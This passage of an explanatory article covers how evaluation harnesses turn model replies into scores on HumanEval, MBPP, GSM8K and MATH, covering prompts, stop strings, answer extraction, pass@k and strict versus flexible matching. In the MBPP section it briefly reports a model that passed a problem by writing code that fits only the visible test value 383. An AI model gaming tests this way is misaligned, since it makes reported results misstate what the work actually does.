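# How evaluation harness choices change reported scores on code and math benchmarks

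## How a model's text becomes a score

Researchers compare large language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with answers that software can check. Four are common for code and math. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python functions, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. Models reply in free text, so a separate program, the evaluation harness, sends the model each problem, finds the answer in the reply and grades it. Two harnesses can give the same model quite different scores.

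Grading rules can disagree about a single correct reply. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B correctly ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." One grading rule in public use accepts an answer only inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around a final result. The reply has no frame, so the rule marks it wrong. A rule that also accepts answers stated in ordinary words marks it right.

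### From question to verdict

A harness starts by building the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's code model Codex. The prompt contained a Python function's name and arguments, followed by a docstring, a comment describing what the function should do, and Codex had to write the rest of the function.

How much a prompt must spell out depends on the model's training. A model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of raw text has learned to continue documents and handles a bare question poorly. Evaluators therefore put a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting) so that the model continues the pattern. Lambert's course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives eight as the customary number of examples for GSM8K. A chat model has been trained further on dialogue and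 can be given the question without examples (zero-shot prompting). A model that has only been pretrained is usually called a "base model", but papers on further training also use that term for whatever model they started from, which may already have had some tuning.

Chat models normally receive the question inside a chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation and often includes a system message with standing instructions. Lyu notes that the default system message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a request to put the final answer in a box. A harness that applies the template therefore adds that request even if its own prompt doesn't mention boxes.

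A chat model can also lose points because the harness treats it like a pretrained one. On the discussion page of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the user SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap in math results between the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The post, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, passed on a report that the raw answers were correct but the grader had counted them all as invalid. The leaderboard's staff replied that the chat model did not follow the format of the few-shot examples.

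Next the model generates its reply, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The harness sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). The harness also caps the length of the reply, and a cap that is too low can affect the score more than anything else. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and changed only the cap. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token cap still cut off 59.2% of the replies. The software that runs the model can also change the score. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such engines, with the same weights and prompts.

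Generation can also stop before the cap, when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or a stop string, which is a piece of text at which the harness cuts off the output. Chen and colleagues used the start of a new function definition as one of their stop strings because Codex would otherwise have kept writing functions.

Next, the harness chooses which part of the output counts as the answer, a step called extraction. The training library XTuner ships a GSM8K extractor with two modes. The strict mode accepts only a number written after four hash marks, the form used in GSM8K's own reference solutions. The flexible mode takes the last number it finds. The harness then cleans the extracted answer, because the same answer can be written as different strings, such as 18, 18.0 and eighteen dollars.

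In mathematics, the harness compares the cleaned answer with a reference, either as text or, in more careful graders, as a mathematical expression. Matching reference text doesn't work well for code, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each program against unit tests, small checks that a given input produces the right output, with an average of 7.7 tests per HumanEval problem. More generally, the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two wordings match are the models being evaluated. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, call this the "Key Problem" in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Unit tests avoid it for code, and short final answers mostly avoid it for mathematics, though the math score then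 depends on the harness finding the answer in the model's text.

Papers rarely write out the whole chain. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps*, do so for a small code model, and their harness is a fair specimen:

1. It sends the HumanEval prompt word for word. For MBPP it sends the description, the first three tests and the opening of a code block.
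2. It allows 128 tokens for the reply and cuts the reply at the stop strings.
3. It removes the code fence, the lines of backticks around a code block, if the reply has one.
4. It searches the first 100 lines for the longest stretch that parses as valid Python and discards the text around it.
5. It joins the surviving code to the benchmark's tests and runs them in a fresh process with a 15-second limit. If no code survives, it runs nothing and records an empty answer.

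The fourth step alone can determine whether a solution passes. Without it, an English sentence below a correct function would cause a syntax error, and the function would fail every test.

Many harnesses also store a record of each problem. One such record on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, covers a GSM8K question about typing speed. It lists the prompt, the stop string, the reference answer 52, the extracted answer 34 and the score 0. These fields don't show whether the model answered 34 or the extractor took 34 from elsewhere in a correct solution, so someone has to read the model's reply to find out.

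### Accuracy and pass@k

The last step is averaging. For mathematics the usual figure is accuracy, the share of problems that the harness marks correct. Code papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a problem. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs and see whether any passes, but that gives a very noisy result for each problem. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of programs, counted the c that passed, and computed

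$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem before averaging over the benchmark. The fraction is the probability that k programs, picked at random from the n without replacement, are all failures. One minus the fraction is then the probability that the pick contains at least one success.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the fraction that fail is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, which equals c/n. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs and 21 ways to pick five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The formula above is right on average over many repetitions. Plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ instead gives about 0.83, and this estimate is too low on average.

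Most code papers report pass@1, but the number of samples per problem (n) used to estimate it varies. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the example of StarCoder, whose developers drew 200 samples from open models and 20 from models they could reach only through an online interface. A larger n makes pass@1 less noisy without systematically raising or lowering it, whereas temperature does shift the score. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred attempts help more when they differ. The choice of k matters most. The main Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

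### What grading errors do to a score

A little algebra shows how a harness can distort a comparison. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are really right, r the share of right answers that the grader credits, and f the share of wrong answers that it credits by mistake. Then

observed accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·f.

Here "grader" means everything that happens after generation, so missing a right answer during extraction lowers r, just as a faulty comparison does. An extractor that looks only for boxed answers lowers r for any model that tends to answer in plain sentences, while weak unit tests raise f.

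If two models both answer 60% of the problems correctly and the grader never credits a wrong answer (f = 0), their scores depend on r, the share of correct answers the grader credits. A model that often writes its answers in a form the extractor misses might have r = 0.50, which gives a score of 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%. A model that nearly always uses the expected form might have r = 0.95, which gives 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. Their reported scores would differ by 27 points even though both models are correct equally often.

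Grading errors distort a comparison far less when they occur at the same rates for both models. If r and f are the same for each, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (r − f). The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead as long as r is greater than f, meaning the grader credits right answers more often than wrong ones. A grader that handles one model's usual output better than the other's is more harmful, and its overall accuracy can hide the problem. In the example, the grader gives the correct verdict on 83.5% of the two models' combined answers.

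*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes an example from outside math and code, in which an automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims in replies to different follow-up prompts. The scorer's pooled F1, a measure of overall accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. When a separate language model regraded the same replies, one reported difference between prompts fell from 9.3 points to 2.3.

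Epidemiologists have long used this formula for imperfect medical tests, with r as the test's sensitivity and 1 − f as its specificity. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, applies it to language models that grade other models. The bias can raise or lower a score. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a grader with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3 overestimates a model's accuracy if the true value is below 75% and underestimates it if the true value is above that.

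If r and f are known, the formula can be solved for a, giving a = (observed − f)/(r − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It requires hand-checked answers from each model, and people are tempted to reduce that work by sharing a correction between models. Using the average r of 0.725 for both models in the example gives corrected scores of 41% and 79%, which are further apart than the uncorrected scores. Fiedler found a more serious error on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where a shared correction led to the wrong one of two models being identified as better with high confidence.

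### Re-scoring and re-running

The cleanest way to measure a grader's effect is to grade the same model outputs again with a different extractor or comparison rule. Because the model doesn't run again, chance in generation can't contribute to the difference. Verma did this with one stored set of Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, while requiring a number after the four hash marks gave 87.87%, a loss of 33 problems. A looser rule doesn't always give a higher score. One that searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Re-scoring takes little compute if someone saved the outputs, and Biderman and colleagues built an option for this into lm-evaluation-harness.

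Changing the prompt requires running the model again. The new answers may differ in both quality and form, and sampling adds noise. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid answer matching with a language model as grader across many prompt wordings, and scores varied much more under rigid matching. Much of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from the grader's sensitivity to format. Grading the outputs from the old and new prompts with more than one extractor helps separate the two effects.

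Greedy decoding does not entirely eliminate variation between runs. Two of Verma's greedy runs with the same stated settings scored 93.18% and 93.25%, a difference of one problem in 1,319.

### The size of one problem

Counting in problems is a useful habit, because the benchmarks differ so much in length. With one reply per problem, a score can only move in steps of this size:

| Benchmark | Problems | One problem, in percentage points |
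|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year's 30-problem set | 30 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 |
| MBPP test set | 500 | 0.2 |
| MATH-500, a subset of MATH | 500 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 0.08 |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that AIME scores are especially sensitive to chance in sampling because the set has only 30 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists one model at 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME 2024 but 84.9 ± 0.3 on MATH-500. HumanEval is also short. When Verma compressed a model's weights to save memory, the model's HumanEval score fell by 3.04 points, or five problems. Biderman and colleagues caution that small gains on HumanEval may vanish if someone samples again at the same temperature. A three-point improvement is about 40 problems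 on GSM8K, 15 on MATH-500, and less than one on a single year's AIME.

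## Code benchmarks for models that only continue text (2021–2022)

OpenAI released HumanEval in July 2021, and Google researchers released MBPP a month later. Most language models at the time continued documents and had little training in following requests, so both benchmarks present each programming task as unfinished text. A HumanEval prompt ends partway through a Python function, while an MBPP prompt ends after a task description and some tests, where the solution would begin.

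### One HumanEval problem, step by step

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand, because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. One of the easiest problems asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. With the docstring reworded and one of its two sample calls left out, the prompt looks like this:

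```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Add 1 to every number in the list and give back the new list.
    >>> incr_list([1, 2, 3])
    [2, 3, 4]
    """
```

The model gets only the prompt. The line starting with `>>>` is a sample call, and the line below it gives the expected result. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a function, so the model has to begin its continuation with four spaces. The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, shows another HumanEval problem with its whitespace visible. Its prompt ends in a newline, and its reference solution starts with four spaces.

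Suppose the model continues like this:

```python
    result = []
    for x in l:
        result.append(x + 1)
    return result

def decr_list(l: list):
```

The function is complete after `return result`, but source files usually contain more than one function, so the model keeps generating code. Chen and colleagues therefore used five stop strings: a newline followed immediately by `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. These match only at the left margin, where the function's body must already have ended. An `if` inside the function is indented, so it doesn't trigger a stop. In the example, the harness cuts the output just before `def decr_list`.

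The harness then builds a complete program. A copy of OpenAI's grading script on Hugging Face joins the prompt, the continuation, the benchmark's tests and a final call that runs them. With one assertion standing in for the benchmark's own tests, the end of the program looks like this:

```python
    return result

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]

check(incr_list)
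```

The script runs the program under a time limit. The sample passes if every assertion holds and the program doesn't crash. A single sample from the largest Codex model passes the `incr_list` problem about 90% of the time. On a harder problem, which asks for a function that undoes a simple text cipher, a single sample passes 0.5% of the time.

Without the last line of the program, Python defines the tests but never runs them. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes an early scorer with this fault, which could pass wrong programs. A later scorer in the same project couldn't process the assertions of eleven HumanEval problems and gave them all zero. When Fetanat re-scored the same answers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a more careful test runner, the number of HumanEval problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 143 to 154, as calculated from the published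 percentages.

The time limit can also affect scores. Chen and colleagues set a three-second limit on APPS, a harder benchmark of contest problems, and also reported scores that credited programs which timed out but failed no test. In a setting where they first discarded programs that failed the three tests in the task description, Codex's pass@1 on interview-level problems was 2.64% without credit for these timeouts and 5.78% with it.

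### Three ways to break a correct solution

Without stop strings, the model in the example keeps writing until it reaches the cap on output length. A second complete function below the first usually does no harm. But the cap often cuts the output off in the middle of a line, and Python parses a whole program before running any of it. A half-written `def decr_list(l:` below a correct `incr_list` is therefore a syntax error, and no test runs. Complete code can also cause a failure if it includes an infinite loop outside any function, because the program times out before it reaches the tests.

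Stop strings can also cut off code too early. Python allows a comment at the left margin in the middle of a function, but a stop string that matches the comment cuts off the rest of the function. If a model puts a helper function below the main one, a stop string can cut off the helper, and the program then crashes on any test that needs the helper.

A lost first indentation does different damage. The joined program then contains these lines:

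```python
    """
result = []
    for x in l:
```

Python parses `result = []` as code outside the function, then reports an indentation error at an indented line that belongs to no block. A one-line solution would also fail, because `return` is illegal outside a function. Sometimes the model leaves out the leading spaces, and sometimes the harness removes them by trimming whitespace from both ends of the output, which is harmless for an English answer.

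NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Korean and English models, notes that models that had only been pretrained often omitted the first indentation on HumanEval. The evaluators inserted it wherever it was missing, for all such models in their comparison. This seems reasonable, since a missing indentation is poor evidence that a model can't program. But the report gives no scores without the fix, so its effect on the scores is unknown. The fix also works only if the later lines are still indented, because otherwise they end up outside the function.

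Extra whitespace at the end of the prompt can cause the opposite error. Codex has single tokens for runs of spaces of various lengths, so after the normal prompt it can produce the whole indentation as one token, as it would in ordinary code. If the prompt already ends with four added spaces, the model has to begin with a bare word instead. If it adds its usual indentation anyway, the first line starts eight spaces in and Python reports an unexpected indent.

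A model that handles the extra spaces correctly can still fail. Its continuation starts without indentation because the prompt already supplied it. If the harness joins that continuation to the benchmark's original prompt, which lacks the four spaces, the first line of the continuation starts at the left margin. The harness has to join the continuation to the exact prompt that the model saw.

These errors count the same as a bad algorithm in the final score. The instructions for OpenAI's *human eval*, the original harness, list the possible results for a sample as "passed", "timed out" and "failed", so an otherwise correct function with a missing indent counts as a failure.

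### MBPP and its worked examples

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short problems. Crowd workers wrote a description, a solution and three tests for each. The researchers kept 500 problems for testing and 10 as a source of worked examples, and used the rest for training and validation.

An MBPP prompt gives the description, usually one sentence, followed by the three tests as Python assertions. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Its first assertion is:

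```python
assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"
```

HumanEval supplies the first line of the function, but in MBPP the model has to write that line itself. The description doesn't mention the name `remove_Occ`, so the model has to take it from the assertions.

The prompt contains the same assertions that are used to grade the answer, so a model can cheat by writing code that fits only those assertions. One problem asked for a function that recognizes Woodall numbers, an integer sequence, but only one of its three tests used a real Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Such cases were rare, but weak tests were a broader problem. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them under the original tests but solved only 29 when the harder tests were added, so roughly 12% of the apparent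 successes were wrong.

Showing fewer assertions in the prompt made little difference. The model solved only three more problems with all three than with one. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, is among the later papers that show only one.

Worked examples show a pretrained model that code follows directly after the assertions, with no explanation in between, and that the function takes the name used in the assertions. They also show that a solution ends after one function, and whatever text separates the examples can serve as a stop string.

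Austin and colleagues varied the number of examples for their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters. They drew 80 programs per problem and reported two figures:

| Worked examples | Programs that passed | Problems solved by at least one program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.23% | 43.2% |
| 1 | 15.30% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 15.14% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 16.77% | 58.4% |

The middle column corresponds to pass@1 and the last column to pass@80. Only the middle column is comparable with a modern pass@1 score, but the paper's headline result, 59.6%, corresponds to pass@80.

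Most of the improvement came with the first example, which added 12 points in the last column, or 60 problems. The second and third added little, which would be expected if the model mainly learned the layout from the examples, since one is enough to show it. However, the prompts without examples gave only the function name, so some of the 12 points may come from other information that those prompts lacked.

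Scores also depended on which examples were in the prompt. With one set, the model solved about 60% of the problems, but with many others it did far worse. Failed programs often referred to a data structure from one of the examples. Some sets led to long, repetitive output that was cut off at the 512-token limit. The model also solved different problems with different sets, so counting a problem as solved if the model solved it with any set raised the total from 59.6% to 66.4%.

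Later papers changed MBPP's prompt format but kept the benchmark's name. NAVER Cloud used three worked examples, but its template for chat models pairs each description with code and omits the assertions, so the examples don't show a model where to find the function's name. The larger HyperCLOVA X model scores higher than the smaller one on HumanEval (55.49% vs. 37.80%) but lower on MBPP (33.41% vs. 42.40%). NAVER Cloud doesn't explain the reversal. The prompt format is one possible cause, but the report doesn't test it.

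Peng and colleagues used no worked examples, but they opened a code block in the prompt to show the model where code should begin. The meaning of "shot" has also varied. When Chen and colleagues tested Codex "1-shot" on APPS, they added one sample input and output from the same task, not a worked solution to another problem.

### When the prompt leaves out the function's name

An MBPP prompt without the assertions must give the function's name some other way. Otherwise the generated function will almost always have the wrong name, and the tests will crash when they call it, even if its logic is correct.

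Fetanat measured how much this matters for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, by drawing 128 answers to each of 257 problems from an edited version of MBPP. When the prompts omitted the name, execution Pass@128 was 12.45%, meaning 32 problems had at least one passing answer. When Fetanat added the expected name to each prompt and generated 128 new answers per problem, Pass@128 rose to 79.38%, or 204 problems.

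The model generated new answers to a changed prompt, so the 67-point difference doesn't show how many of the original answers would have passed if the harness had renamed their functions. Sampling chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 172 problems. Broken tests are also unlikely, because every reference solution passed in the test runner. In the original run, the same model also solved 154 of the 164 HumanEval problems, which always give the function's name.

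The right name didn't turn up in 128 attempts because the names came from crowd workers, and some are hard to guess. Given only the description of the character-removal problem, a model might generate a reasonable name such as `remove_first_last` or `remove_occurrences`. It is unlikely to generate `remove_Occ`, with a capital O, and further attempts mostly produce other reasonable names.

MBPP prompts have therefore differed in what they tell the model besides the description:

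| Source | What the prompt adds to the description |
|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues, with worked examples | Three assertions and one to three solved problems |
| Austin and colleagues, without worked examples | The function's name |
| *Dr. Boot* | The first assertion |
| Peng and colleagues | Three assertions and the opening of a code block |
| Fetanat, original run | No function name |
| Fetanat, second run | The function's name |

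The problems can also differ between versions of a benchmark. Austin and colleagues checked and edited 426 of the original problems by hand, clarifying descriptions, correcting tests and replacing unusual function signatures. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones.

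## Worked examples and fixed answer phrases in math benchmarks (2021–2024)

A harness can test a program by running it, but it has to find a math answer in the model's text before checking it. In early math benchmarks, the model writes its answer after an agreed mark or phrase, and the harness reads only that part of the text. This works if the model follows the convention. In 2021, models learned the convention by training on a benchmark's own solutions. From 2022 on, they mostly had to learn it from a few worked examples in the prompt.

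### Hash marks in GSM8K

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K. Its problems take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and people wrote the solutions in ordinary sentences. In the dataset files from OpenAI, each solution ends with a separate line that holds four hash marks and the final number. One problem, reprinted in *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), asks how many pounds of lettuce a shopper bought for 14 dollars at 2 dollars a pound. With the wording shortened, its solution ends like this:

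```
She bought 14 / 2 = <<14/2=7>>7 pounds.
#### 7
```

The double angle brackets mark arithmetic for a calculator to perform. When a model wrote the opening brackets, an arithmetic expression and an equals sign, the harness computed the result and inserted it in place of the model's own digits. The first GSM8K scores therefore measured models with a calculator, unlike most later scores. The calculator had minor bugs, and fixing them raised one of the paper's results by about 1%.

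OpenAI's scorer, as described in *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026), finds the first instance of four hash marks followed by one space and a number, removes any commas from the number, and compares the remaining string with the reference. Replies that end in `Answer: 6` or `#### $6` therefore fail. This rule was sensible in 2021 because Cobbe and colleagues trained their models on about 7,500 solutions that all ended in the same format. After 20 passes through them, a model was unlikely to put its answer anywhere else.

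### Boxes in MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 12,500 competition problems. Each reference solution is written in LaTeX, with its final answer in a box. Many of the answers are fractions, roots or intervals, so searching for the last number wouldn't work. Hendrycks and colleagues graded by exact match, reasoning that each answer has only one form after cleaning.

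Whether an answer matches the reference depends a lot on how the strings are cleaned before comparison. Widely copied code for MATH deletes spaces, puts a zero in front of a leading decimal point, drops a short left-hand side such as `x=`, and rewrites both `2/3` and `\frac23` as `\frac{2}{3}`. Rules like these can reconcile different notations for the same expression, but they don't test whether two different expressions are equal. For example, 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number, but their strings still don't match after cleaning.

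Not all later harnesses kept the box around answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper on Stanford's HELM harness, describes a MATH setup with eight worked examples by default. HELM strips the box from each answer and leaves the value between LaTeX dollar signs. A setting determines whether the examples include full solutions or only answers, so "MATH with eight examples" can refer to two quite different prompts.

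### The Minerva prompt

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained Google's Minerva models on mathematical web pages and research papers. For MATH they used one fixed prompt with four worked examples. Each example gives a problem and a full solution with a boxed answer, then repeats the answer in a set phrase. An example about lifting weights ends with this line:

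```
Final Answer: The final answer is $16$. I hope it is correct.
```

The harness extracts the text between "The final answer is" and "I hope it is correct". The closing sentence marks where the answer ends, since a period alone could be confused with a decimal point. The MATH-500 prompt in *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on how models choose their next token, includes the same opening phrase but omits the closing sentence. The paper's printed search pattern ends the answer at the first period, so it would read 12.5 as 12.

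Lewkowycz and colleagues drew eight examples at random, dropped any with diagrams, and kept four short enough for most problems to fit alongside them within 1,024 tokens. If the input was still too long, the harness cut it from the left, removing the start of the first example but keeping the new problem intact.

The Minerva researchers wrote their cleaning code after reading reference answers and outputs from both Minerva and an OpenAI model, davinci-002. The code keeps only what follows the last equals sign, deletes words such as "dollars" and "mph", and removes commas from whole numbers. A computer algebra program then checks whether the answer and the reference are equal. Compared with exact string matching, this check raised the MATH score of the 62-billion-parameter Minerva from 26.5% to 27.6% and that of davinci-002 from 18.7% to 19.1%. These gains were small compared with the gap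 between the best published MATH score before Minerva, 6.9%, and the largest Minerva model's 33.6%.

Majority voting had a much larger effect. When Lewkowycz and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and graded only the most common final answer, the largest model's score rose from 33.6% to 50.3%. This method also depends on extraction and cleaning, because the harness can count two solutions together only if it identifies their final answers as the same.

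None of these graders checks the reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of those with correct final answers had wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. Because a MATH score counts only correct final answers, on hard problems it is noticeably higher than the share of correct solutions.

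### What worked examples change

Worked examples show a pretrained model which phrase to end its answer with. One example is probably enough for this, as it mostly was for Austin and colleagues' code prompts.

Examples with full solutions also prompt the model to show its working, which can improve its answers. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give final answers without any steps, its GSM8K score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They changed the training rather than the prompt, so the drop may not be the same size in few-shot prompting, but examples that show only final answers also encourage the model to skip the steps. When adding examples raises a score, some of the gain may come from better reasoning and some from answers that the extractor can now find.

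Chat models are a harder case because they have already learned a style for answering questions in training, and worked examples may not override it. In *vSkipper*, Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) gave Llama-3-8B five worked examples through its chat template. In 271 of 1,319 replies, about a fifth, the model still didn't give its answer in a form the strict GSM8K rule accepts. The chat version of Qwen2.5-72B had a similar problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

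The template itself can change a score. In *zip2zip++*, Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026) evaluated two small Llama 3.2 models whose chat template inserts the current date into the system message. Rerunning GSM8K on a later date changed their scores by 1.3 to 1.7 points, or about 17 to 22 problems.

GSM8K has never had one agreed prompt. Lewkowycz and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on step-by-step prompting. Geng and colleagues used two worked examples, and Da and colleagues used five. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, uses ten by default, and its prompt specifies a last line that begins with "ANSWER:", while EvalScope's prompt specifies a boxed answer.

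### Strict and flexible matching as code

Evaluators who wanted to credit right answers in the wrong format added a second, looser rule. According to the lm-evaluation-harness documentation on *Filters*, one task can apply several extraction rules to the same outputs, and each rule produces its own line in the results table. For GSM8K the harness has two, which it labels "strict-match" and "flexible-extract". A simplified version of the pair looks like this:

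```python
import re

def clean(text):
    return text.replace(",", "").rstrip(".")

def strict(reply):
    found = re.search(r"#### (-?[0-9.,]+)", reply)
    return clean(found.group(1)) if found else None

def flexible(reply):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?[0-9][0-9.,]*", reply)
    return clean(numbers[-1]) if numbers else None
```

The first function looks for a number after the hash marks, and the second takes the last number in the reply. Both remove commas and a final period before the harness compares the result with the reference.

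Take an invented problem. A school fund holds 1,200 dollars, pays out 500, and then receives two gifts of 250. How much does it hold now? The reference is 1200, because the gifts replace exactly what the fund paid out. The table shows how the two functions grade five possible endings:

| End of the reply | Is the answer right? | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 1200` | Yes | 1200, credited | 1200, credited |
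| `#### $1,200` | Yes | Nothing found, rejected | 1200, credited |
| `It now holds $1,200.` | Yes | Nothing found, rejected | 1200, credited |
| `It holds $1,200 again, as the gifts replaced the $500.` | Yes | Nothing found, rejected | 500, rejected |
| `It holds $700, down from $1,200.` | No | Nothing found, rejected | 1200, credited |

The second reply fails strict matching because of the dollar sign; `#### 1,200` would pass. The last two replies both end on a number that isn't their answer, so flexible matching rejects the correct reply and credits the incorrect one. In the earlier formula, the strict rule mainly lowers r, the share of right answers that get credit. The flexible rule usually raises r, but it can also raise f, the share of wrong answers that get credit.

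Small differences in the code change these verdicts. The flexible mode in XTuner doesn't remove commas or a final period, so it would compare `1,200.` with `1200` and reject the third reply. It also accepts a lone comma as a number, so if a reply ends "1200 dollars, as before", it extracts the comma as the answer. XTuner's strict mode takes the last number after hash marks, while OpenAI's scorer takes the first. The two disagree if a model answers correctly and then invents and solves another problem.

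The word "strict" doesn't specify which answer format is required. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a GSM8K task with step-by-step examples, in which strict matching requires the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number. A reply that ends in `#### 1200` would fail.

### Published scores under both rules

Geng and colleagues report both kinds of score for identical models. They were testing a way to make models process text in fewer tokens, called zip2zip, and their own improved version, zip2zip++. They further trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small chat model from 2024, with each method and once without compression:

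| Version of Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K strict | GSM8K flexible | MATH-500 strict | MATH-500 flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 37% | 75% | 12% | 36% |
| zip2zip | 4% | 36% | 1% | 15% |
| zip2zip++ | 22% | 68% | 1% | 24% |

For MATH-500, the strict rule required the Minerva answer sentence, while the looser grading used a symbolic check. Strict matching halves even the uncompressed model's GSM8K score. The choice of rule also changes the measured effect of compression, since zip2zip++ trails the uncompressed model by 15 points under strict matching and by 7 under flexible matching.

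Strict scoring also exaggerated some improvements. One change to how the compressed model numbers its token positions raised strict accuracy by 14 points but raised accuracy under the looser, flexible rule by only 2.7. When Geng and colleagues trained the final version twice with different random seeds, the run with the lower flexible score had a strict score about 4 points higher than the other run's.

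Geng and colleagues relied on the flexible scores but still treated the strict failures as meaningful. The compressed models also did worse on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, so they had lost some of their ability to keep to a requested format. That interpretation seems right, because a strict GSM8K score measures both arithmetic and format compliance. The score is misleading mainly when a paper presents it as a measure of arithmetic alone.

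Flexible matching failed on a larger model. In 275 of 1,319 replies, a 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3-medium gave a correct answer and then started an unrelated problem. It scored 49% under flexible matching and 66% under strict matching. Geng and colleagues then switched to a combined rule, which takes the number after the hash marks if there is one and the last number in the reply otherwise. The model scored 70% under this rule, and no other model's score changed by more than half a point.

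Da and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with FlexiDepth, a modified version that skips some of the model's layers to save computation, and found that the choice of matching rule reversed the result. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, FlexiDepth scored 5.53 points lower than Llama-3-8B under flexible matching (about 73 fewer correct answers) and 5.31 points higher under strict matching (about 70 more).

Each rule was unfair to a different model. The original Llama often left out the hash marks or put a dollar sign after them, so strict matching found no usable answer in 20.5% of its replies, compared with 9.2% for FlexiDepth. FlexiDepth sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" below its answer, and flexible matching then took 95 as the answer. This happened in 2.9% of its replies and in none of the original model's.

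Da and colleagues also settled on a combined rule, under which skipping layers lowered the score by 3.26 points. This is the most believable of the three figures because the rule avoids both failures they had diagnosed. A combined rule would still misgrade the last two replies about the school fund, because they contain no hash marks and it would fall back on the last number.

Some developers publish two scores instead. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, lists patterns for GSM8K answers, including hash marks, "ANSWER:" and "answer is", and finally any number near the end of the text. Liquid AI also reported a loose score because Google's Gemma 3 models did poorly under the strict one. The loose score counts a substring match, so a wrong answer of 15 or 500 could be marked correct when the reference answer is 5.

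### MMLU and DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

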